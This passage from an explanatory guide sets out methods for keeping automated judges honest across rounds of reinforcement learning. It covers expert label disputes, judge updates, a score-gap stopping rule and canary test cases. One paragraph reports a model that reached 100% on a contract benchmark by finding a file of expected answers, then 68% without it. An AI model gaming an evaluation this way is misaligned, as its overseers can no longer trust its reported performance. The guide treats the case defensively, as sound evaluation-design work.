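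Experts' first labels can be wrong as well. In *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (2026), one rater's initial scores differed from the final average by 0.123, and their double-checked scores by 0.077. Some large disagreements arose because raters had interpreted an argument differently, and others because they had misjudged how many of its claims were correct. Discussion resolved nearly all of these disagreements. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) describes a check of 30 attempts at computer tasks that another benchmark's annotators had marked as successful. Under the checkers' own guidelines, 8 were failures.

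*Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) describes a labelling process in which a senior expert settles ordinary disputes and a larger group decides cases where reasonable experts differ deeply. The group's decision gives the judge a stable target, though another group might reasonably have chosen differently.

A stronger judge can help a team decide which cases experts should see. In *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026), a person reviewed 69 cases in which only one of two judges, JEV and GPT-6, matched the benchmark's label. The person sided with GPT-6 in 57 cases and with JEV in one. Neither judge matched the label on 15 other cases from the same benchmark. A team that shows people only the cases where two judges disagree will miss errors that both make, so it should also show them some randomly chosen cases.

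### A procedure for several rounds

Developers can freeze the judge during each round of training, so that scores are easier to compare, and update it between rounds to catch new errors it might otherwise miss. *LegalEvolver* (2026), a system for predicting court judgments, keeps its rubrics fixed while it trains the policy, then revises them using the new policy's outputs.

Luo and colleagues describe robot-training systems with further safeguards. FIERCE rescores all stored attempts with the current version of its judge before updating the policy. EvoHIL adopts a new version of its judge only if it is accurate enough on held-out cases. In RLER, updating the judge between rounds raised robots' success rates from 64% to 84% on one task and from 60% to 86% on another. The final rates were 8 to 12 percentage points higher than with a fixed judge.

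The steps below combine these methods with the anchor test. None of the studies tested the whole sequence.

1. Before training, calibrate the judge on labelled answers and check it on different ones. Record the model version, prompt, rubric, sampling settings, any scored examples and the software that reads the scores. Set aside an anchor set and a fixed set of requests for measuring the policy.

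2. During a round, change nothing about the judge. If the anchor test shows that a hosted judge has changed anyway, pause the run.

3. After the round, have people grade a random sample of the new policy's answers to the fixed requests, mixed with old answers. Keep the judge's scores hidden until they have finished, then let experts settle the disputes. If they change the standard, regrade the old answers too, and keep both sets of labels.

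4. Keep the judge if it still ranks the new answers much as people do. Otherwise, revise the rubric, refit the calibration or retrain the judge on newer answers. Keep a fixed base rubric for comparison, and adopt the new judge only if it does better on new held-out answers without doing clearly worse on old ones.

5. Before starting the next round, have the new judge rescore the stored answers from earlier policies. Do not join its scores to the old training curve without this step.

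To decide when to stop trusting the score, a team can compare two gains after each round, as *VeriFine* does:

gap = |change in training score − change in independent score|

The independent score can come from people or from a reference judge, but it must use the same scale as the training score. Suppose the training score rises by 0.8 points in a round while human ratings of the same answers rise by 0.1, with a margin of error of 0.2. Sampling error in the human ratings can't explain a gap of 0.7, so the team should stop using the training score as evidence of progress. If the margin were 0.8, the team would need more human ratings before deciding.

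Even if the gap is small, the team should stop if the judge no longer ranks new answers better than chance, or if it gives nearly all of them the same score while people still see differences.

Wahi recommends adding a few test cases that no honest answer could pass. In one set of 47 contract cases, the expected answer to one case was to report an ordinary full stop as a serious violation. A model still scored 100% because it had found a file with the expected answers. Without access to the file, it scored 68%. For a judge without reference answers, a team could use requests that are impossible to fulfil and treat full marks from the judge as a warning.

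If the score fails one of these checks, the team should return to the last saved policy whose improvement people had confirmed. If the team replaced the judge but continued from the latest policy, that policy would keep any behavior the old judge had wrongly rewarded.
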